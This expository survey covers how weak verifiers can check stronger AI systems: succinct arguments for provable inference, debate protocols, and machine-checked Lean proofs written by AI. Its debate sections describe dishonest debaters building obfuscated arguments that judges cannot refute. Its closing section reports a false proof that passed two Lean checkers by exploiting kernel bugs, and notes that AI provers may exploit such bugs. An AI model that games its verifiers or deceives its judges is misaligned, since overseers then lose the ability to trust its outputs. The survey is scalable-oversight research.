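The GKR verifier still has to read the whole input. For a language model, the input includes billions of weights, which the verifier may not have and the developer may not want to reveal. A certificate for an NP claim can be just as long. There is strong evidence that interactive proofs cannot in general be much shorter than the NP certificates they replace, according to ZKProof (2020), an initiative to standardise such proofs.

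In 1992 Joe Kilian avoided this problem by using a weaker kind of soundness. His protocol uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint.

1. The prover writes out a probabilistically checkable proof but does not send it. It hashes the proof in small blocks, then hashes pairs of fingerprints, then pairs of those, until one fingerprint is left. It sends that one, typically 32 bytes long.
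2. The verifier names a few random positions in the proof.
3. The prover sends the bits at those positions, with the fingerprints that connect each of them to the one it has already sent. For a proof of a trillion blocks this takes about 40 fingerprints per position.

The fingerprint commits the prover to a fixed text, because to change an answer later it would need two texts with the same fingerprint. Many such pairs exist, since there are far more texts than fingerprints, but nobody knows a feasible way to find one for a good hash function. Micali then removed the back-and-forth between prover and verifier by computing the verifier's questions from a hash of the prover's messages, so the proof becomes a single file that anyone can check. These files are called succinct arguments, or SNARKs.

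Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call the two guarantees statistical and computational soundness. Sumcheck has statistical soundness, so a cheating prover cannot raise its chance of fooling the verifier above the stated probability, however intelligent it is or however much hardware it has. A succinct argument is sound only against provers that cannot break its cryptography, and a prover far stronger than its verifier is the most likely to break it. Different succinct arguments also rely on different assumptions. Fast factoring would not by itself break a hash function, but a method for solving the related problems on elliptic curves would break arguments that rely on those curves.

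### Proving which model produced an answer

A customer who sends a question to an AI company has to trust the company about which model wrote the reply. A succinct argument can let the customer check this. The company publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, and each reply comes with a proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

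In 2025 the cost was prohibitive. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose compiler that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove each token of output from LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. The costs reported in 2026 vary widely:

| System | Model | Text processed | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | one pass | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
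| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 s | not given | not given |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | about 9 s, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports the zkLLM measurements, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports those for DeepProve, which ran on 32 processor threads without a graphics chip. The times are not directly comparable because the hardware differs, but the trend is clear. Sable's 92.5 seconds come to about 0.02 seconds per token, on a model more than four times the size of LLaMA-2-7B.

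*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) combines sumcheck with hash-based commitments and runs the prover on a single graphics processor. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. The soundness error is about 1 in $10^{31}$, assuming an idealised hash function.

Much of the difficulty lies in specifying exactly what the model computes. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which are rounded at every step, so the result can change with the order of the additions. A single changed token can then alter everything after it. Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. This version picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard test text. For two newer models, the whole-number versions score within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge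 test. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so a company that wants to prove its replies has to serve that version.

FlashProve, from Anthropic and academic collaborators, handles a much larger model, with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 72 to 94 times the resources needed to run the model. FlashProve's proof keeps the weights secret, whereas about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak them. However, Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof by default certifies only one token, the most likely next one, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply, including any random choices made in writing it.

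Such a proof is less useful between equals than these figures suggest. A Sable proof takes at least 41 times as long as the computation, so the original 4,096 tokens took about two seconds. A peer with the same graphics processor and weights could repeat the computation in that time, rather than spend 19 seconds on a processor core checking the proof. The proof is useful when the verifier lacks the hardware or the weights, or wants evidence that a third party can check later.

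Methods that need less computation give up some soundness. In the lightweight protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI*, the prover commits to every intermediate value of the computation and then reveals only those along a few random paths from output to input. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12. A prover that cheats once may well go undetected, so the method suits auditors who will make many checks and can punish a company they catch cheating.

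### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained models to prove to a verifier that their answers are right. A proof that a model produced an answer does not show this. People write the verifier by hand and prove it sound, meaning that for any question it rejects a wrong answer with high probability, whatever the model says. The model answers a question, then tries to convince the verifier. Its verifiability is the proportion of questions for which it succeeds. A model with a verifiability of 96 percent is right on at least 96 percent of questions, minus the verifier's soundness error.

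They tested this on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and the proof is the pair $(-1, 3)$, because

$$(-1)\times 84+3\times 30=6.$$

Suppose a prover claims that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, and supplies the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The verifier checks the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. The verifier doesn't need to ask the prover any questions, and it never accepts a wrong answer.

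A transformer with 6.3 million parameters, trained only on answers, found the correct greatest common divisor for 99.8 percent of pairs of numbers up to 10,000 but gave no proofs. A model trained on examples of valid proofs was right 98.8 percent of the time and proved 60.3 percent of its answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted its proof, raised the share of answers proved to 78.3 percent but took four million more training steps. The best method added intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the examples and raised the share to 96.0 percent. That model also found proofs for pairs that needed more steps than the examples showed, so it had learned more than how to copy the steps.

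This is a small example of the problem with verifying a system of equal power. The model that proved 60.3 percent of its answers also answered more than a third of the questions correctly without being able to prove it. A user who acted only on proofs would have had to discard those answers.

Greatest common divisors are also an easy case, since the verifier could compute them itself with Euclid's algorithm, which needs fewer than twenty divisions for numbers of this size. Amit and colleagues had to train a model for this task alone, and a model that proves many kinds of answers would need a sound verifier for each kind. Their reinforcement method has been more influential than the experiment, because training against automatic verifiers has since become a common way to improve language models.

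### Why incompleteness does not stand in the way

Sumcheck is sound because two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree in at most $d$ places. Peano arithmetic can prove this, and the proof covers every message that any prover could send, whether the prover reasons in Peano arithmetic, in set theory with a Mahlo cardinal or in no theory at all. So the verifier never has to prove that the prover's axioms are consistent.

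People can therefore prove a verifier sound once, as an ordinary theorem. Anthropic and its collaborators did this in Lean for FlashProve's protocol, and *ArkLib* describes a Lean library of such proofs for succinct arguments. However, Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not guarantee that the published protocol, the Lean version and the running program match.

The sumcheck verifier accepts a claim because of a particular calculation, and its theory can bound how often that calculation goes wrong. This is different from the principle that Löb's theorem denies to a parent system, "if I accept a claim, it is true", where accepting a claim means proving it in one's own theory.

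Trust in a theory becomes an issue again if the claim is itself about proofs. A successor could use a succinct argument to show its parent that it has a proof of at most a billion symbols in a theory $T$ that some action is safe. If the cryptography holds, the parent knows the proof exists without having read it. To conclude that the action is safe, the parent must also trust $T$ for proofs of that length. Pudlák's method justifies this trust if both systems use $T$ and the parent has room for the longer proof that the method requires.

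### What the proof certifies

An interactive proof or a succinct argument certifies that a specified computation gave a certain result. A Sable proof, for example, shows that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B with the published fingerprint produced a given reply to a given question, but the reply may still be false or dangerous.

Greatest common divisors have a complete mathematical definition, so a proof that the computation was correct also proves that the answer is right. Deciding whether a contract is fair, however, requires human judgement at some point. Chen and colleagues explain that the classical protocols assume the whole computation is mathematically defined, and that they do not carry over unchanged to a computation that must query an outside source whose workings nobody can inspect.

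## Can such protocols work when the question rests on human judgement?

Suppose an AI system drafts a contract with 1,000 clauses and claims that an experienced lawyer would accept every one of them. The lawyer has time to read only a few. Sumcheck needs a formula for whatever the verifier is checking, and nobody can write the lawyer's judgement as a formula.

Complexity theorists treat a source of answers such as human judgement as an oracle. A computation can ask it a question and get the answer in one step, without access to how the oracle works. A web search or a laboratory measurement can also play this role. The computation itself can still be precise, for example "ask the lawyer about each clause, and answer yes if every reply is yes".

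### Why the algebra fails

In the three-switch example, the verifier finished by computing $f(3,7,5)$. It could do this, even though 3, 7 and 5 are not switch settings, because $f$ had a formula. Now let $f(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ be 1 if the lawyer would accept a contract with three optional clauses, each either in (1) or out (0). The lawyer can judge the eight possible contracts, but none has its first clause set to 3, so the verifier has nothing to compare with the prover's last message.

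A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and the contract with 1,000 clauses shows why a cleverer protocol would not help. Suppose a verifier asks the lawyer about at most $m$ clauses.

1. If every clause is acceptable, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3.
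2. Now make one clause unacceptable, choosing the one that the verifier is least likely to ask about. The verifier asks about it with probability at most $m/1000$.
3. A cheating prover sends the messages that the honest prover would have sent for the good contract. The verifier can notice a difference only if it asks about the bad clause, so it accepts with probability at least $2/3 - m/1000$.
4. Soundness requires this probability to be at most 1/3, so $m$ must be at least 334.

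If the claim concerns all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ optional clauses, the verifier needs about a third of $2^n$ questions, by the same argument. A machine with polynomial memory can still check the combinations one at a time. For a suitable oracle, PSPACE therefore contains claims that have no interactive proof.

Cryptography does not remove the problem. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024), Barbara, Chiesa and Guan studied an oracle that gives an independent random answer to each question. They proved that for some computations of $t$ steps, the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle cannot grow more slowly than $t$. This holds even if the protocol is interactive and only has to be sound against provers with limited resources.

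### Debate between equals

The lawyer's task becomes much easier if a second AI system reads the contract and looks for faults. If it names clause 417, the lawyer reads only that clause. If every clause is acceptable, the system cannot name one that the lawyer would reject. The lawyer then answers one question instead of 334, provided that the second system can find a bad clause when there is one.

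*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through debate. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate has narrowed to a point about passports that is easy to check, so the judge doesn't have to compare every feature of the two places.

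To see how much debate could achieve in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program $H$. If Alice makes one statement $x$ and Bob makes one reply $y$, Alice can win on question $q$ exactly when

$$\text{there is an } x \text{ such that, for every } y,\quad H(q,x,y)=1.$$

With more turns, "there is" and "for every" keep alternating. A standard theorem shows that every question in PSPACE can be written in this form if the number of turns may grow polynomially. For instance, Alice and Bob can settle who has a winning strategy in the game of naming places by playing it, while the judge checks that each name is legal.

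Counting primes gives another example. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. She has to say how many of the 169 are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice divides that half again, and after about ten rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and test that number. For the primes below $2^{300}$, the same debate takes about 300 rounds.

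These debates do not require a polynomial. If the dispute comes down to a single human judgement, the judge makes it. The result that debate covers PSPACE therefore relativizes.

Sumcheck is sound whatever the prover's abilities, because the verifier's random questions expose a false claim. In debate, Bob has to expose the false claim. If Alice could count the primes below $2^{300}$ and Bob could not, Bob would not know which half to dispute. Equal power prevents one theory from proving another consistent, but it helps in debate, and two copies of one model have equal power. The copies can also improve by debating each other, as Go programs have improved by playing against themselves.

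Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical question and worry that judges may keep believing a false statement that fits their existing beliefs. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of which has a reason to be truthful. The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no AI system has.

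### Debates that the honest side can afford

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater to polynomial time while still allowing a dishonest one unlimited time. In its basic protocol, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation, including the human judgements it uses. The other, Bob, names a step he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

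For a computation of $T$ steps, each honest debater does about $T\log T$ work, and the judge consults the oracle a constant number of times. The judge must also be able to cross-examine the debaters by questioning copies of them that have not seen the debate. Otherwise a dishonest Alice could change earlier steps to suit Bob's objection. Without cross-examination, the number of oracle questions is still constant, but the judge's other work grows with the memory the computation uses.

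Real people disagree, so a second protocol treats each judgement as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one for a clear flaw in its method. Alice must estimate what share of people would agree with excluding it, say three quarters. If Bob objects to the estimate, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

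Small errors in many such estimates could add up. The protocol therefore depends on a number $K$ such that, if the probability of each judgement changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer changes by at most $K\delta$. The judge needs to make on the order of $K^2$ judgements, regardless of $T$. This saves work only if $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt T$.

For the 1,000-clause contract, $K$ is about 1,000, because a small drop in every clause's chance of passing lowers the chance that all of them pass by almost a thousand times as much. So $K^2$ is about a million, and reading the whole contract would take less work. The constants are also large, so even when $K=1$, the published protocol takes about 20 million samples to estimate the disputed probability to within one part in 600.

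Both protocols also require Alice to produce an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. For a large program, this means documenting why every piece of code works. The debate over primes did not need such an argument because it expanded only the disputed half, but this only works if Bob can tell which half is wrong.

### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this assumption had failed when people debated physics questions before human judges. New rules dealt with several dishonest tactics. Cross-examination, for example, stopped debaters from making an ambiguous statement and choosing its meaning later. But dishonest debaters could still build long arguments for a false conclusion, and neither side could find the faulty step. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but the judge did not, and the argument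 looked much like an honest one.

Lucas's evidence that $2^{67}-1$ is composite, which came without factors, shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice had told him that the number was prime, and had offered two claims as proof:

- it has no factor from 2 to 100 million;
- it has no factor from 100 million to 12.2 billion, just above its square root.

Lucas would have had good evidence that one of the claims was false. To identify it, he would have needed to know roughly where the smallest factor lay, and Cole found that factor only in 1903. If Lucas had guessed wrongly, Alice would have been defending a true claim. Alice need not have known the factors either, so the two would have been equally powerful, and neither could have found the flaw.

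Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They doubt that their example, which also uses factoring, would cause trouble in practice, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find. Their physics examples are more worrying. To construct such an argument, a dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would support the false answer and has about an even chance of being true, then defends it with another such sub-claim, and so on. After ten sub-claims, at least one is almost certainly false, but an opponent may not know which.

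The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. A dishonest critic of a correct proof can make the same claim as an honest critic of an obfuscated one, that there must be an error somewhere. Checking a few steps rarely helps, since nearly all the steps are correct in both cases. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only claims in the class MA. These are claims with certificates that a verifier using random choices can check in polynomial time, so debate loses most of the power it has in the PSPACE theorem.

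### Making Alice find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by changing what each side has to do. Bob no longer has to find the false sub-claim. Instead, Alice has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities:

1. Alice breaks the claim into $q$ sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
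4. Alice breaks that sub-claim down in turn. After $d$ levels, a human judges the statement that remains.

Alice gains points only if she correctly says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the points are proportional to his error. Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of a composite number into 100 ranges and claims that none contains the smallest factor. Bob cannot find the factor, so he gives each range a 1 percent chance of containing it. If Alice picks a range and says that 1 percent is too high, she will usually be right, but Bob's estimate will be off by only one percentage point. To gain much more, Alice would have to find the factor.

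Equal power helps Bob here. His estimates only need to be good enough that Alice cannot tell them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that achieves this with not too much more computation than Alice uses. In the proof, Bob's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in a step. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion, so each step must use only a few.

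An honest Alice could also lose, because Bob might give low probabilities to many true sub-claims. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if making each sub-claim's answer wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$.

Suppose a claim about a drug is true if most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so this argument has $\rho=4$. The contract has $\rho=1{,}000$ because a single bad clause makes the claim false, and each clause has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the bad one.

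If Alice can answer every sub-question and the argument is $\rho$-stable, Alice's expected score is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on almost all questions, whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, a suitable strategy for Bob limits Alice's average score to at most $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions Alice answers correctly, plus a small error. Only the first guarantee requires stability, so the protocol may reject a true claim if its argument is unstable, but obfuscation does not help a false claim. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

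Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends delicately on many imprecise judgements. This advice is reasonable for a review of drug studies, but less reassuring for a contract or for the claim that a program contains no harmful instruction, where a single exception matters however the claim is worded.

### A debate with a matching limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gave a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable argument. Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, and Alice loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

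Suppose a conclusion needs the support of at least 50 of 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 support it. If the conclusion lacks a majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. A claim picked at random from the 66 is then false with probability at least 17/66, slightly more than a quarter. If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single error would change the result, so Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

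At each level, Bob follows a false claim with probability at least $1/\rho$, so over $d$ levels he catches a dishonest Alice with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, this bound is 1 in 64, and 300 repetitions bring the chance of missing the lie below 1 percent. With 99 papers at each level, examining every branch would mean checking 970,299 statements.

This guarantee applies to each question, whereas the guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the Bob that defeats a dishonest Alice may depend on Alice's strategy in a complicated way, which makes training harder. Li and colleagues' Bob doesn't have to find flaws, so a short program could replace him, but an honest Alice still has to know the answers.

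Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. When every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, Bob and the judge together must ask on the order of $\rho^d$ questions. This is consistent with doubly efficient debate, where the judge may need to consult the lawyer about only one clause of the contract, but Bob must first predict the lawyer's opinion of all 1,000.

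### One prover and a few random checks

Bob's part is so simple that a verifier might not need him. Chen and colleagues showed in July 2026 that a single prover is enough under certain conditions. The proof of Barbara and colleagues' impossibility result relies on computations in which changing one oracle answer can change the outcome. Chen and colleagues therefore considered $\varepsilon$-robust computations, whose result stays the same if at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong.

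Their cheapest protocol for this case combines a succinct argument with spot checks:

1. The prover lists every question the computation put to the oracle, with the answers, and sends a short fingerprint of the list.
2. The prover gives a succinct argument that the computation reaches the claimed result if those answers are correct.
3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ random entries and puts those questions to the oracle.

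If $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, the verifier asks 200 questions, even if the computation used a million judgements. If more than 1 percent of the listed answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 14 percent, and repeating the checks reduces it. If no more than 1 percent are wrong, robustness means the result is still correct.

The other protocols make different trade-offs. In the table, $2^{-\sigma}$ is the chance of accepting a false claim, and $d$ is the number of rounds of questions when later questions depend on earlier answers. The counts omit constant factors, and the second also omits logarithmic factors.

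| Condition | Sound against | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$-robust, all questions fixed in advance | any prover | $\sigma/\varepsilon$ |
| $\varepsilon$-robust, later questions depend on earlier answers | any prover | $\sigma d/\varepsilon$ |
| $\varepsilon$-robust, later questions depend on earlier answers | provers with limited computing power | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | provers with limited computing power | 1 |

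In the last case the computation need not be robust. As in sumcheck, one question at a random point is very likely to expose false answers. Chen and colleagues suggest using this method for a database, which one can extend to a polynomial. The method doesn't suit human judgement, because the random point is usually something a person can't judge, such as a contract with a clause set to 3.

Chen and colleagues propose asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against individual mistakes, but verifying the contract still takes a lot of work. Suppose 101 lawyers judge each clause and always agree. Just 51 wrong answers about a single clause, out of 101,000 in total, would still change the result. The spot checks would require about 4,000 judgements, more than one lawyer would make by reading every clause once.

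A verifier can get by with much less human judgement when a conclusion rests on many overlapping pieces of evidence. If one bad item is enough to make the claim false, the verifier needs a rival that can find that item.

### Experiments with debaters and judges

The first debate experiment used images instead of language. Irving and colleagues trained a small network, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. Two players that could see the whole image each named a digit, one of them falsely, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six random pixels the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time, but after a debate that revealed six pixels, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time. With four pixels the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. When the liar didn't have to commit to one digit, the honest player won only 74.4 percent of the six-pixel games,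 which supports the theory's emphasis on fixing a claim before the questioning starts. The players chose their moves by extensive search, and neither could lie about a pixel.

Later studies used questions about long texts that only the debaters could read. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people argue about short stories. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time after consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer that was wrong half the time. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) used language models in a similar design. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, and the judge could decline to answer.

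In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy and weaker language models 76 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent when they answered without the source text or a debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on more kinds of task that year, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when both had the same information.

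These studies tested the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute, and mostly supported it. But the debaters could look up the relevant passage, so flaws were usually easy to find. The studies provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find, and they did not test the stability condition. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates remain the more direct test of whether an honest debater can always refute a lie with reasonable effort, and in those debates the honest debater often could not.

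The theorems also assume that people judge a single step reliably, since they treat human judgement as the definition of a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues' theory allows for such mistakes. In their protocol, a human questions one AI system and rejects its claim as soon as a check fails. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also adds a chance of rejecting a true one. If the system answers adequately and the human checks correctly in 95 percent of rounds, a true claim is guaranteed only a 36 percent chance of passing 20 checks.

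They also ran simulations in 2026 in which one language model questioned another's answers to two sets of difficult problems, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the researchers told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, the questioner rejected most of its defences. No people took part, so the simulations did not measure how reliably a human would carry out the checks.

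Developers have also begun to use debate in training. According to Li and colleagues, large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has used a similar method, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism.

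## How far can machine-checked proofs written by AI be trusted?

If an AI system writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean's, a small program inside the proof assistant, called the kernel, checks that each step follows, so nobody has to judge that themselves. This is the most developed working case of a weak verifier checking a far stronger prover. In 2026 it allowed mathematicians to accept proofs much too long for anyone to read. It also failed several times, mostly because the checking software had a bug or the formal statement wasn't the one people wanted proved.

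### What the kernel checks

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. Checking a proof is therefore like checking that a program never adds a number to a word. Take the statement "if $A$ and $B$ are true, then $B$ and $A$ are true". One proof is a function that takes a pair of proofs, one of $A$ and one of $B$, and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel computes that the result has the type "$B$ and $A$" and accepts the proof. If the function returned the pair unchanged, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

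People and AI systems rarely write these expressions directly. They write higher-level instructions, such as "simplify both sides", which other parts of Lean turn into an expression. A bug in those parts normally does no harm, because the kernel checks the finished expression.

The kernel does not check whether the axioms are true. Most Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms, which make statements that imply each other equal, let a proof treat equivalent objects as equal, and let it pick an object from any non-empty collection. An author can add other axioms, including false ones, or leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on and show whether its proof relies on "sorry". The kernel also can't check whether a definition matches its name, so if an author defines "prime" incorrectly, theorems that use the definition will not be about prime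 numbers.

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and a dishonest author could use them to tamper with the check. For proofs from an untrusted source, Lean's developers recommend a separate tool called comparator. It compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, checks which axioms the proof uses, and has Lean's kernel check an exported copy of the proof.

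Incompleteness hardly matters here, because Lean's kernel checks one proof at a time. Anyone who relies on the result must assume that Lean's axioms and rules are consistent, but that assumption is the same whether a student or the most capable AI model wrote the proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the review a referee's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and published the 129-page proof in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, launched a community project, expected to take years, to write a proof in Lean.

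Claude completed the proof in 11 days in 2026. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents running an internal model wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, 29,500 of which are used in the final proof. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after switching to a platform that stored a map of which theorems depended on which, so an agent could choose its next task without remembering everything the others had done. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, only occasionally told the agents what to prioritize.

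The proof is more than five times as long as Lean's library Mathlib. Reading it at one line every two seconds, forty hours a week, would take about three and a half years. Lean's kernel had checked the steps, so people had far less to check. A check in Lean showed that the proof used only the three standard axioms, and the tool comparator confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem already in Mathlib, which human experts had reviewed.

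Comparing the statements was necessary because a small slip can produce a different theorem. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. A two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but lets $a$, $b$ and $c$ be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since $0^3+0^3=0^3$, that version is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but will reject any attempted proof.

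A mistake in the formal statement of a theorem is more dangerous when it makes the theorem easier to prove, because the checker will accept the proof. For example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covered only exponents divisible by 4 would be true and would follow from an argument Fermat knew.

Buzzard also ran the check himself. His own computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it, so the computational obstacle was only the need for a bigger computer. Buzzard isolated the code from the rest of his system because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

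### A proof accepted before people understood it

Mathematicians had understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades before Claude formalised one, but for the Unique Games Conjecture the formal proof came first. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, and the value of either one determines the other's value. It holds that, if variables can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some assignment obeys nearly all the rules from puzzles in which every assignment breaks nearly all of them.

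Aaronson wrote that people were "pretty sure" OpenAI's proof was correct, citing the Lean certificate. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the same result for years and was among the first to read the paper. She found it so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining how it avoided known impossibility results, and its central construction was unlike anything she had seen. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one key component achieved, and it answered by combining claims scattered through the paper.

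In ordinary refereeing, complaints like these would be good grounds for doubting the theorem. They matter much less when there is a certificate, because the kernel checks the formal proof, not the paper. To find out whether the conjecture is true, a reader needs only to understand its statement, which takes a paragraph, and confirm that the Lean version expresses it. The certificate is little help to someone who wants to use the new construction on another problem.

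The kernel's advantage over the model that wrote the proof was that the model had to put every step into a form that can be checked without judgement. The kernel was not faster, more knowledgeable or more ingenious than the model.

### When the checker accepts a false proof

Even when a protocol is sound, the program that carries it out may contain a mistake that a clever prover can find. This happened to Lean several times in the summer of 2026.

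On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious file could have used the bug to prove anything, but only by running a program alongside the kernel. Such a program could already get around the kernel's checks in cruder ways. Comparator was not vulnerable.

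A more serious bug came to light three days later, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar, who had earlier worked on verifying the kernel of HOL, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The disproof had no gaps marked "sorry" and no extra axioms. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it.

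On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers say they pushed a repair one hour later, in an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), explain that the kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, and that the bug could get past comparator too. Nanoda had a different bug, also recently repaired, and the same false proof relied on both bugs.

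Two independent checkers protect well against accidental errors. If each wrongly accepted one flawed proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. That calculation doesn't hold if the prover looks for bugs, since it can build a single proof that exploits a bug in each checker. A second checker still helps, because the prover then has to find two bugs instead of one.

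Harrison trusted HOL Light's proof about itself because an unknown bug was unlikely to show up there first. That is reasonable when a person is trying to write a valid proof, but less so when the prover is an AI system trained to get proofs accepted, which may come across such a bug while trying whatever works. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying "This is going to keep happening."

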